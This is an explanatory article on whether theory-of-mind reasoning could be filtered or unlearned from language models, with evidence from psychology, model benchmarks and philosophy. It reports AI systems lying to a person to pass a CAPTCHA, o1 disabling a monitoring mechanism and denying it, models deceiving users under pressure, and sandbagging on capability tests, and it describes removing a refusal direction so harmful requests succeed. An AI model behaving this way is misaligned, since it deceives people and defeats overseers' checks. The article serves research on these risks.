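# Removing mental-state reasoning from language models by data filtering or unlearning

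## What mental-state reasoning is and why some would remove it from AI

Mental-state reasoning, which psychologists usually call theory of mind, is the ability to work out what an agent believes, wants, knows or intends, and to predict from that what the agent will do. People use it all day, mostly without noticing. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an onlooker sees a woman searching through her purse and concludes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do at least some of this from text. The ability makes them more useful as assistants but could also make them better at manipulating people, so some AI safety researchers, and at least one law professor, have proposed AI systems that lack it or lack some of what it depends on. A language model could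 in principle be made this way by data filtering, which removes the relevant text from its training data, or by machine unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses the ability.

### Where the idea comes from

The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe these states directly and because an observer can use them to make predictions. In their first experiment, they showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a person struggling to reach bananas. They paused each tape near its end and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She picked the right one in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah had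 understood what the person wanted, but they conceded that this experiment could not settle the matter, because she might have been completing a familiar sequence of actions or choosing what she would have done herself.

A better test needs a situation in which a person's belief and the facts lead to different actions. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised one for children in 1983, which Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) retell in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. A boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes off to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Children are asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know the chocolate has been moved. A child who gives this answer has predicted Maxi's action from his belief. Most three-year-olds consistently say the drawer,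 whereas guessing would produce a mixture of answers.

Psychologists call this kind of test a false-belief task. According to the abstract of the 1983 paper, none of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly for both stories they heard, compared with 57 per cent of the four- to six-year-olds and 86 per cent of the six- to nine-year-olds. Wellman and colleagues later pooled 178 studies and found the same shift with age, from below chance to above it, across countries and versions of the task. However, Bloom and German (2000) point out that the task also requires memory and the ability to follow a story.

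Wimmer and Perner also studied deception, by continuing the story so that the main character wanted either to mislead a rival about where the object was or to tell a friend the truth. Children who had understood his false belief also predicted, 85 per cent of the time, that he would send the friend to where he thought the object was and the rival to the other place. The children used the same knowledge of what the character believed to predict both an honest answer and a lie. Much of the argument about removing this ability from AI depends on its having both uses.

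Researchers have since given such stories to language models. Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new ones, so that no model could have memorised the answers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes this result and others in which GPT-4 matched or beat adults, for instance at understanding indirect requests. However, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small changes to the stories could make the older GPT-3.5 fail.

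### How a model could lose an ability

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine what word or piece of a word it predicts next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over a huge corpus of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. Developers don't set out to teach mental-state reasoning at this stage, but the corpus includes many sentences, in novels, quarrels and office emails, whose next word depends on what somebody thinks. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) suggests that a model may come to represent mental states simply by learning to predict such text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a much smaller set of data, such as examples of good answers to questions. It changes the same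 weights at a small fraction of the cost, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it.

Filtering takes place before or during pretraining. Developers decide which kind of text teaches the unwanted ability, search the corpus for it using a word list or a smaller model that classifies documents, and delete what they find. The new model never trains on the deleted text, so nothing learned from it has to be removed later. Filtering is expensive because it requires pretraining a new model and cannot fix an existing one. It also works only if the remaining text does not teach the ability anyway.

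Unlearning starts from a trained model and needs two collections of text. The forget set represents what the model should lose, which here might include false-belief stories with questions about them. The retain set represents what it should keep, such as arithmetic, chemistry and descriptions of objects. Further training then changes the weights so that performance falls sharply on the forget set and holds steady on the retain set. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) sets out the three tests researchers use to judge the result: the target is gone, everything else remains, and the removal survives an adversary's attempts to undo it. Even choosing the texts is difficult for mental-state reasoning. Ordinary conversation fits neither set well, because the model should keep its command of conversation but lose the guesses about other people's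 minds that conversation relies on.

### The case for removal

A deceiver needs an idea of what the listener already believes and what the listener will conclude from a given remark. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, cites psychological studies suggesting that human deception depends on foreseeing and influencing another person's mental state, and she sees the same danger in language models that are sensitive to what their users know. Her example is GPT-4, which got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites) by claiming to be a human with a visual impairment. The lie worked because it gave the person an innocent explanation for an odd request. If tailored deception requires a model of the listener's mind, a system without one should be unable to tailor its lies to the listener.

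The connection also appears in mathematical models, where the agents' motives are known. *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) describes simulated buyers and sellers that reason about each other. A buyer that can predict how the seller will interpret its choices hides its real preference by feigning interest in the item it likes less. Alon did not have to program this bluff separately, because it benefits the buyer and an agent that models its opponent's inferences can find it.

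Nguyen's survey lists more possible harms. Language models can already infer an author's age, gender and education from text, even after someone has tried to anonymise it. Nguyen expects that better mental-state reasoning would also expose beliefs and preferences, which would help fraudsters personalise their approaches. Models might gain undeserved trust or encourage emotional attachment. AI agents might exploit one another or collude in secret while people are supervising them. Most of these harms are predictions. The studies Nguyen cites show models guessing traits or misleading evaluators, but they do not isolate mental-state reasoning as the cause.

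Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, focus on models deceiving their own developers. They begin with tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o1 model switched off a monitoring mechanism that interfered with its task and later denied knowing anything about it. They argue that safety tests should measure mental-state reasoning to help tell whether such behaviour comes from something like an intention or only imitates patterns in text. They tested open-weight models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, found that the models did worse as questions about characters' minds grew harder, and concluded that none of them could yet scheme. Those models are now old and were far from the strongest of their time.

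Proposals to build AI without full mental-state reasoning predate today's chatbots. An entry on Arbital, an archived website about AI alignment, describes a "behaviorist genie", an advanced AI that understands material objects and technology but models human minds only in some restricted way. One hoped-for benefit is that such a system would not manipulate its users psychologically. In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant, of DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the related argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* that safety researchers should begin to prioritise designs that "work well in the absence of human models" (quoted in MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter*, 2019). Neither proposal explains how to apply the idea to a language model, which is trained entirely on text that people wrote.

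In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, an essay in Noema Magazine, Penn State law professor Martin Skladany asks lawmakers to impose "datarails", meaning bans on certain material in training sets. He would exclude neuroscience and behavioural economics, including research on loss aversion, anchoring and the effects of framing a choice in different ways. Developers would document their exclusions and disclose a random sample of their data, and governments could pay hackers to find out whether a model had learned the forbidden material. He argues mainly that datarails are more practical than restrictions on outputs, because developers can inspect a dataset before they use it but cannot foresee every way users will get round an output restriction.

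Datarails would remove much less than mental-state reasoning. The banned research describes how people in general go wrong, which is different from tracking what one particular user believes. A model that had never read about loss aversion could still say where Maxi will look. Skladany allows that AI might rediscover human weaknesses from the way people ordinarily communicate. He thinks developers should filter anyway, which is reasonable if the aim is to make manipulation somewhat harder, but filtering would not guarantee that the ability was gone. Removing mental-state reasoning would also fail to prevent some forms of manipulation. Skladany blames social-media feeds for polarising the United States by showing people content meant to outrage them, and a ranking system can do that from records of clicks, without modelling what anyone believes.

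### The case against removal

Much of what people want from an assistant depends on mental-state reasoning. Street gives the example of a user who types "Help me file my tax return". The user may want a tax adviser, help with filling in a form, or an explanation of how taxes work, and a good answer depends on working out which. A teacher needs to judge what a pupil already understands to pitch an explanation at the right level. Moral judgement also depends on this ability. Whether to resent a friend who left you off an invitation list depends on whether the friend meant to. Street extrapolates most of these examples from human psychology, but a system probably could not handle the tax request well without guessing the user's purpose.

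Partly removing the ability might be worse than leaving it intact. Street imagines an assistant that has access to a user's email, mistakes the user's complaints about a boss for a wish to resign, and sends a resignation letter. A model that still acts on guesses about people, but guesses badly, loses some of the benefits of mental-state reasoning without becoming safe.

Removing mental-state reasoning could also weaken defences against bad actors. A sailor might ask for the hardest knot to untie, but so might someone who plans to tie up a victim, and a model that can infer the second purpose might refuse. In Alon's simulations, sellers that reason about the buyer's reasoning learn to discount its bluffs. Similarly, an AI agent that buys, sells or negotiates with strangers on a person's behalf would have a harder time noticing a swindle if it could not represent their hostile intentions.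 One conjecture is that defenders gain more from mental-state reasoning than attackers do, because recognising bad intent seems easier than sustaining a deception that adapts to its victim.

However, Alon's results suggest that a defender may need less mental-state reasoning than the attacker has. Agents that reasoned very deeply about others became good at seeing through bluffs, but they also began to find intentions in random or harmless behaviour, as a paranoid person does. Alon's remedy is an agent that watches for signs that its predictions about its opponent are failing, then switches to a fixed strategy that makes exploitation unprofitable. This protects the agent even against opponents that reason more deeply than it does, though it still has some mental-state reasoning of its own.

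Street reports that children become more cooperative as their mental-state reasoning develops, but also that the ringleaders among school bullies are better at it than their followers or victims. An AI that could not model people would be poorly suited to a common approach in safety research. Human values are hard to write down, so much of the field tries to have AI learn them from what people say, do and approve of, according to Kumar and Garrabrant.

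A developer that removed mental-state reasoning would be selling a less helpful assistant than its competitors, so it would probably need a law or agreement that bound them too. Skladany expects foreign companies to accept American datarails to keep access to the American market, but he has in mind the loss of some research literature, which few customers would notice. Nguyen lists unlearning among the promising remedies, but wants methods that reduce the risks of the ability and keep its benefits. Experiments would be needed to find out whether the two can be separated.

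### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, nobody has published an experiment that pretrains a language model without mental-state text and then tests what it can do, or one that unlearns mental-state reasoning and then tries to restore it. Nguyen recommends unlearning but does not test it. In early 2025, Hu and colleagues still described a more modest study, of which kinds of pretraining text strengthen the ability, as future work.

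Tang and Khanna have come closest, by trying to make models unlearn deception itself. From two models with 32 billion weights each, they collected cases in which a model answered a neutral question correctly but gave a false answer once its instructions told it, for example, to keep the user happy. They then trained the models to identify the pressure and answer honestly regardless. The share of deceptive answers to new questions fell from over 50 per cent to under 3 per cent, but as few as ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive examples could restore most of the old behaviour.

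After this training, the models could still register what the user wanted to hear, but this no longer led them to give a false answer. Removing mental-state reasoning would be a much deeper intervention, and one of Tang and Khanna's side results suggests which other abilities it might damage. In a simpler version of the training, the models practised answering as if the pressure were absent. They almost stopped deceiving, but they also became worse at following harmless instructions and at keeping secrets an operator had entrusted to them.

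All other evidence has to come from related research that measures something different. Experiments on hazardous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, show how well filtering and unlearning remove information and how fast it returns, but mental-state reasoning is a skill and may not behave like factual knowledge. In ablation studies, researchers switch off specific parts of a network to see which abilities get worse. This shows which parts an ability depends on, but not whether training could rebuild it.

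Other work studies how the ability arises. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tracks false-belief performance during pretraining and finds that it depends on model size and the amount of training text. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) examines 41 models with public weights to study what false-belief reasoning the statistics of language alone can support. Deaf children of hearing parents provide something close to a natural filtering experiment, because they miss much of the family's talk about what people think and feel. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they often don't reach milestones until adolescence that hearing children pass before school. But these children can also watch faces and play with other children, while a model trained on filtered text has only the text that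 remains.

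## Which ability is to be removed, and how its absence could be shown

Anyone running the missing experiment would first have to decide what the model should lose. Four things are called mental-state reasoning or are closely related to it: knowing the vocabulary for mental states, inferring what other people believe and want, using those inferences to predict or influence behaviour, and making claims about one's own mind. A model could lose any one of these and keep most of the rest, and only the second and third have much to do with manipulation.

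### Four possible targets

Mental-state terms such as think, want and intend are the easiest target to define, since a developer can list them and delete or block them. But the story of Maxi and the chocolate can be told without these words, by describing only who moved what and when Maxi was out. A model with no word for belief could still continue the story by sending Maxi to the cupboard where he left the chocolate.

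Inferring a mental state means working out what someone believes or wants from what they have seen, said or done. A model that had lost this ability would fail on Maxi's story, but it might still predict where he will look if the prompt stated that he thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard. This would limit the safety benefit of removing the ability, because people often state their beliefs. A dishonest assistant would not need to infer what a user believes if the user writes "I think someone has hacked my bank account."

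Models can also show the reverse gap, inferring what a character knows but failing to predict what the character will do. In one story from SimpleToM, a test that Gu and colleagues published in 2024, a can of soup contains a piece of broken glass and Sarah puts the can in her shopping basket. She can't see into the can, so she will probably pay for it. A model can answer correctly that she is unaware of the glass and yet predict that she will report it to the shop. Gu and colleagues call this a gap between explicit inference and implicit application. Hu and colleagues mention a similar result from 2023, in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track characters' beliefs but struggled to work out the actions that would follow.

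A developer might want to widen this gap, so that a model understood people but could not influence them. The model would also have to lose the ability to predict people's reactions, because a model that can predict how someone will react to a message can draft ten messages and send the one it predicts will get the most useful reaction.

A model's claims about its own mind are also distinct from its ability to reason about other minds. A chatbot that says it has no feelings can still detect that a user is upset, and there is now some experimental evidence on how independent the two are.

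### Denying minds while reasoning about them

Developers commonly fine-tune chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and this safety training also makes them less likely to claim consciousness or emotions. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the training also weakens the models' reasoning about people. They switched off the effect of safety training in three small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, to see which behaviors returned.

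A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Earlier research had found that refusals depend largely on one direction, a fixed pattern in these numbers that is strong when the model is about to refuse. Kim and colleagues located it by averaging the lists over 260 harmful requests and subtracting the average over 260 harmless ones. They then replaced *x*, the list at a given point in the model, with *x* − *r*(*r*·*x*), where *r* is the pattern scaled to length one. This deletes the pattern and keeps everything else. They did this as the model ran, without retraining it. On a standard set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from between 2 and 8 per cent to between 77 and 100 per cent.

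The models then rated, from 0 to 10, how much of a mind various things have. For example, they rated whether the average robot has consciousness and whether a cheetah experiences emotions. Without the refusal pattern, ratings rose by 2.3 points for chatbots, 2.1 for machines, 2.3 for natural things such as the ocean, and 1.6 for animals. The models also rated themselves 2.1 points higher on consciousness and 2.9 higher on agency.

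Scores on three tests of mental-state reasoning did not change significantly. They rose by 2.4 percentage points on MoToMQA, which has true-or-false questions about characters in short social stories, and by 0.8 on SimpleToM. They fell by 4.2 on HI-ToM, in which characters move objects between containers and tell each other things in private. The tests had only 70, 400 and 200 questions respectively, so these results are weak evidence that nothing changed. Given the margin of error, the real fall on HI-ToM could be about nine points.

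In July, the team repeated the comparison in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) and found a change on HI-ToM of 0.2 points, this time with a margin of about two points either way. They also tried a second intervention, adding a "consciousness vector" to the models' activity. This vector is the pattern that distinguishes text affirming an AI's consciousness from text denying it, and they extracted it from about 3,000 examples. The averages for the three models are below. MMLU is a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

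| | Unmodified | Refusal pattern removed | Consciousness vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of own mind (0–10) | 2.2 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Rating of chatbots | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Rating of animals | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Rating of humans | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| MoToMQA, correct answers | 78.6% | 77.2% | 74.3% |
| HI-ToM, correct answers | 40.5% | 40.7% | 33.7% |
| MMLU, correct answers | 64.1% | 64.1% | 62.0% |

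Removing the refusal pattern more than doubled the models' ratings of their own minds and barely changed the test scores. Kim and colleagues conclude that neither intervention impairs theory of mind, but in their own figures HI-ToM scores fell by a statistically significant 6.8 points with the consciousness vector. This could be general damage, since they accepted a loss of up to four points on MMLU when they chose the vector's strength. HI-ToM also includes questions about where an object really is, so the models may have lost track of the objects rather than anyone's beliefs.

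Measurements inside Llama-3-8B agree with the main result. In the March study, Kim and colleagues compared the model before and after fine-tuning, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two patterns that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Fine-tuning lowered the similarity between the pattern for attributing minds to non-humans and the safety pattern by 0.17. For the pattern for correct answers about people's mental states, the similarity changed by 0.001. The researchers found no significant shift when they replaced the mental attributes with physical ones, such as a robot's durability, so the subject of robots did not explain the result.

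Both interventions barely changed the ratings of humans, and the belief tests are about humans. The experiments therefore show that a model can deny that chatbots and mountains have minds while reasoning about people as well as before. They do not show what would happen if a developer trained a model to deny that people have minds. Even then, the denial would only be something the model had learned to say. If a developer fine-tuned an assistant never to speculate about what users think, its scores would collapse on any test that requires it to name a thought. The assistant might still choose the reply most likely to persuade users, because the training would not have penalised that.

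The independence may not hold for every model. In the July paper, Kim and colleagues say that when they began, suppressing claims of consciousness made all the models they looked at worse at theory-of-mind tasks, but that this changed with each new release. They call it an engineering accomplishment. A developer who suppressed such claims in a new model could not assume that its ability to reason about people had either survived or been lost.

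### What a test score measures

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about whether language models have a theory of mind partly because some mean that a model gives the answers people give, while others mean that it reaches them by the same computation. They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it sees its reflection and touches its own head. They imagine an engineer who hears of the test and programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, so that the robot passes without recognising anything.

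Hu and colleagues prefer to study the computation. For removal, behaviour matters more, because a model that manipulates someone through crude shortcuts has still manipulated them. The computation also matters, because nobody can test every situation. If a model used one general procedure to reason about all minds, breaking it should cause failures everywhere, and a modest sample of tests would reveal them. If it relied on many separate shortcuts, a developer could break the ones the tests happen to cover and leave the others working.

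Some evidence suggests that an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was closer to the second description. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, start from the idea that a theory of mind should be a single causal account of how beliefs and desires produce actions. They gave GPT-4o every combination of circumstances in two small invented worlds. In the first, a character stands beside a closed box, fifty steps from a covered basket, and each container holds apples, oranges or both. He should take fruit from the box unless he believes it holds only a kind he dislikes. In the second, he chooses between a film that starts in five minutes and one that starts in ninety, with genres in place of fruit. Each situation in one world has an exact counterpart in the other.

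GPT-4o did well in each world taken separately, where its predictions agreed better with a rule-based model of human reasoning than with simplified versions that ignored beliefs, desires or effort. But its predictions in one world correlated only 0.48 with the corresponding predictions in the other, whereas a single abstract theory would produce a correlation near 1. Its inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well (0.78), but those about desires hardly did (0.18). Even within one world, when GPT-4o inferred a belief or desire from an action and the researchers fed that inference back in, it did not reliably predict the same action.

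Muchovej and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that such models have a theory of mind. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to remove the ability, because GPT-4o was socially proficient anyway and may have had no single thing in it to remove. They tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken it.

### How recent models score

By 2026 researchers were reporting near-perfect results on plain false-belief questions. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested for the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to let their own knowledge affect their estimates of what others believe. OpenAI's GPT-5 showed no sign of the bias. In every condition, it put the chance that a character would look in the place consistent with her belief at about 100 per cent. GPT-4o was erratic, averaging 43 per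 cent in one condition and 77 per cent in another.

Other tests require the model to act on its inferences. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked six models to create beliefs in simulated characters without talking to them. A model could move objects and direct characters in and out of rooms. To make a hotel guest wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, for example, it might let her see the clock there, send her out and then move it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, though its results varied more than theirs between settings such as a hospital and a military base.

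All the models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. This probably reflects difficulty more than any reluctance to deceive, because creating a false belief requires the extra step of hiding something, and the humans showed the same pattern. Slater and colleagues, however, consider it a good sign for alignment. The study also shows that the gap between inference and use can persist in newer models. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of successfully creating a false belief were about an eighth of the odds of answering the matching questions correctly, though for GPT-5 there was no clear difference.

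In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play games for points. In one game, the model played an employee who chose in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as human players. In a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted to opponents of different sophistication and outperformed people.

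Models score lower when they have to list everything each character in a story believes. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tests for such errors using 895 stories. The best model scored 61.6 per cent at extracting the relevant beliefs, on a measure that penalises both omissions and false additions. When the researchers supplied the beliefs, the best score for classifying them was 86 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference answers, after its answers on a small sample were checked against human ones, so these scores partly measure agreement with Claude.

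A model may also answer well while making little use of the mental states in the prompt. In *DialToM* (2026), models use a profile of a speaker's mental state to forecast how a conversation will continue. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, compared 50 pairs of written reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. It found that Gemini tended to check each option against the profile, while GPT-5 often stopped at a superficial match and in five cases did not engage with the profile at all.

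Most of these results come from models released in 2025. Stronger models have followed, so the results are best read as a minimum for what the leading models can do now, and as the starting level for any removal.

### Why a low score does not prove absence

A model may fail a test of mental-state reasoning because the test is hard in some other way. Hu and colleagues discuss a story in which a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate" and Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label. Several older models correctly answered that she expects chocolate. They gave the same answer when the bag was transparent, and critics concluded that they had no real grasp of belief. But people also do worse on such altered versions, though not as badly as the models. A model could fail this version because it doesn't connect transparency with what Sam can see, which is a gap in its knowledge of physics.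 Making tests harder to pass by shortcuts adds more demands of this kind.

The wording can mislead too. In a written story, a statement that Sam can't taste the bag's contents looks like a clue, but an experimenter acting out the scene with a real bag wouldn't need to say it. Hu and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful could make this worse by encouraging them to find significance in irrelevant details.

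A model sometimes has an ability that the prompt does not bring out, so testing it with only one prompt can underestimate that ability. In the inspection game, GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points a round, far less than people did. When Sohail and colleagues instructed it to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average rose to 27.8, which did not differ significantly from the human result.

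The same experiment shows that a higher score is not proof of accurate prediction. With the new prompt, DeepSeek's model rose from 18.0 to 25.1 points, although its predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 14.2 to 22.4 while predicting worse than chance. Across the groups, players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped these two models mainly by making their play less predictable.

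A model could also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do this if it could tell that its developers were testing for an ability they meant to remove, and if it had some reason to keep that ability. It would have to work out what the testers wanted and what they would conclude from a mistake, so the failure would itself be a product of mental-state reasoning. Inability is easy to fake on false-belief tasks, because a model that always names the object's real location gives the same answers as a three-year-old or a model that has lost the ability.

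Unlearning could unintentionally teach a model to fail tests of mental-state reasoning while leaving the ability intact. If the forget set consists of false-belief stories, the easiest way for training to lower the score may be to make the model fail at stories of that type. It would then do badly on the story of Maxi and the chocolate but still infer what its users believe. This is the reverse of what Hu and colleagues call "training away", in which a company updates a model on the very examples it failed, so that it passes them without learning anything general.

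### What would make a claim of absence credible

A model without the ability would still get some predictions right, so it helps to work out in advance how it would behave. In Muchovej and colleagues' first world, the right prediction is the nearby box in 85 per cent of cases, so a model that ignored the character's mind and always chose that box would score 85 per cent. Muchovej and colleagues also built simplified reasoners for comparison, each of which ignores either beliefs, desires or effort, and these give a more exact standard. A model that had lost only its ability to reason about beliefs should match the reasoner that ignores beliefs case by case, including in its mistakes.

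The same approach can be applied to games. Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models to each player's choices. The simplest learns which of its own moves have succeeded and does not represent the opponent. A second tracks what the opponent has done, and a third also accounts for how the opponent will respond to the player's moves. After a successful removal, the simplest model should describe the language model's play best, even against an opponent that punishes such play or with a prompt that helped before the removal.

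Each test of belief also needs a matching test of the other abilities it requires. MoToMQA pairs its questions about minds with factual questions about the same stories. For example, one question asks whether Arthur wanted to help Marta, and another asks whether he told her to go to the personnel department. A model that fails both kinds has probably failed to follow the story. A drop only on the questions about minds is much better evidence that the model has lost mental-state reasoning. Belief questions involving transparent bags similarly need a matching question that tests only whether the model understands transparency.

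The tests should then vary in form as well as content. Some should require the model to state a belief, some to predict an action, and some to bring a belief about, as in Slater and colleagues' rooms. Some should contain no mental-state terms, in case the model has only learned to fail when those terms appear. Whoever chooses the forget set should not see these tests beforehand. If the removal worked only on questions resembling the forget set, the model would do much worse on those questions than on tests in unfamiliar formats.

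Showing that the ability is absent would also take far more questions than most current tests contain. With 70 true-or-false questions, the score of a model that guesses has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which could hide a good deal of surviving ability. Narrowing the margin to two points takes about 2,400 questions.

Testers should try to make the model succeed, for example by letting it reason at length, showing it worked examples and prompting it to consider each character in turn. Prompting may not help if the model is deliberately underperforming, so they should also fine-tune it briefly on correct answers and see whether it improves faster than a model that never had the ability.

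## How much human writing presupposes minds

Mental-state reasoning is harder to filter out than virology. A developer can find virology by looking for documents about viruses, but people's beliefs and purposes come into writing on almost any subject, often without being named. How much text a developer would have to remove depends on what counts as presupposing a mind.

### Four layers

Some words, such as *know*, *want* and *hope*, refer to mental states explicitly. Others, such as *steal* and *lie*, describe outward acts but also imply something about a person's mental state. A man who walks out of a restaurant in someone else's coat has stolen it only if he knew it wasn't his, and a woman who says something false has lied only if she didn't believe it. *Promise* and *apologise* work in a similar way. A filter that uses a list of mental-state terms would miss these words.

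Some utterances contain neither kind of word but make sense only given the speaker's purpose. "It's cold in here" can be a request to shut the window, and "Nice parking" can be a complaint. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classification from psychology in which non-literal communication is one of seven kinds of mental state, alongside beliefs, desires and emotions. Mental states are most implicit in plain descriptions of behaviour that only a belief explains. A man on his way to the station stops, pats his pockets and runs back to his house. Readers conclude that he thinks he left something at home, though the sentence describes only his movements.

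This story contains all four layers:

> Ruth knew that her brother wanted the last of the cake, so she hid it in the bread bin and lied that the dog had eaten it. "And then it put the lid back on the tin," said Tom. He waited until she had gone to the shops. Then he opened the oven, the fridge and the bread bin, ate the cake and shut the lid.

Deleting the mental-state terms removes *knew* and *wanted*, and very little changes:

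> Ruth hid the last of the cake in the bread bin and lied to her brother, saying the dog had eaten it. "And then it put the lid back on the tin," said Tom. He waited until she had gone to the shops. Then he opened the oven, the fridge and the bread bin, ate the cake and shut the lid.

The words with an intention built in are *hid*, *lied* and also *waited*, since to wait is to stay because one expects something. Without them the story reads:

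> Ruth put the last of the cake in the bread bin and told her brother that the dog had eaten it. "And then it put the lid back on the tin," said Tom. He stayed in the kitchen until she had gone to the shops. Then he opened the oven, the fridge and the bread bin, ate the cake and shut the lid.

Ruth is still lying, and any reader can tell. Tom's answer is absurd as a remark about a dog and works only as a hint that he doesn't believe her. Removing what the two of them say leaves this:

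> Ruth put the last of the cake in the bread bin. Her brother stayed in the kitchen until she had gone to the shops. Then he opened the oven, the fridge and the bread bin, ate the cake and shut the lid.

What remains is a false-belief task. It names no mental state and reports no speech, but a reader who has to say where Ruth will go for the cake when she gets home will choose the bread bin, for the same reason that Maxi goes to the cupboard. The reader can also tell that her brother didn't know where the cake was, because he tried the oven and the fridge first. Getting rid of this evidence means deleting everything the two people do:

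> The last of the cake was in the bread bin. Later, the bread bin was empty.

A word list can make the first of these deletions, and a longer list can make most of the second. To recognise Tom's hint, a filter must be able to infer what a speaker means. The developer would therefore need a model with good mental-state reasoning to prepare the data for a model without it.

People readily attribute beliefs to others when they see only behaviour. *Modeling the Acquisition of Mental State Verbs* (Barak, Fazly and Stevenson, 2012) describes an experiment by Anna Papafragou and colleagues in which adults and children watched silent videos and guessed which verb a speaker would use. In one video, a boy takes food to his grandmother, but another character has replaced her in bed. Viewers suggested belief verbs more often for this scene than for one in which the grandmother was there as expected,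 and adults did so more than children. Because the viewers all knew these verbs already, the experiment doesn't show whether a language model could infer the beliefs without ever having seen the words.

### Arguments from philosophy

The British philosopher Paul Grice gave a reason to think that all ordinary text involves minds. In *Meaning* (1957), he pointed out that spots can mean measles without anybody intending anything, whereas a person who means something by an utterance intends her audience to respond in some way, for instance by coming to believe something. She also intends them to recognise this aim, and to respond partly because they recognise it. Grice compared two ways of informing a man that his wife is too familiar with a neighbour. A photograph of the pair would convince him however he came across it, but a drawing would convince him only if he realised that somebody was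 trying to tell him something.

On this account, understanding a speaker involves recognising how she is trying to affect one's mind. Grice's best-known later example is a reference for a philosophy job that says only that the candidate's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader works out that the referee thinks he is bad at philosophy, since a referee with anything better to say would have said it. If Grice is right, a developer can't avoid text that presupposes minds by choosing impersonal subjects, because even "Water boils at 100 °C" was written by someone who intended readers to believe it.

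John Searle replied with a case in which Italian troops capture an American soldier in the Second World War. The soldier wants them to believe he is a German officer, so he recites the one line of German he remembers from school, which asks whether the listener knows the land where the lemon trees bloom. He has the intentions Grice described, but his words don't mean "I am a German officer". Meaning also depends on convention, and a model can learn conventions from which words occur together. Ruth Millikan argued further that listeners usually go straight from words to a belief about the world, much as they do when they see something for themselves, and think about the speaker's intentions only when communication goes wrong.

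These replies weaken the argument as it applies to filtering. Grice may have explained why the sentence about water exists, but a model can predict the word "boils" without representing the author's purpose. The reference letter supports Grice better, because if the next sentence is about the committee's decision, a model that interpreted the letter literally would predict the wrong one.

In *Perceiving* (1957), the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm asked whether statements about belief could be translated into statements about behaviour. He began with a logical peculiarity of statements about belief. "Tom opened the tin" can't be true unless there is a tin, but "Tom believes that the cake is in the tin" can be true whether or not the cake is there. To translate the second sentence, one might say that Tom would open the tin if someone gave him the chance. But he would do so only if he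 wanted cake, thought the object in front of him was the tin, and didn't think Ruth was watching. Every attempt to complete the translation brings in another mental-state term. Chisholm concluded that describing believers requires a vocabulary that describing physical objects does not.

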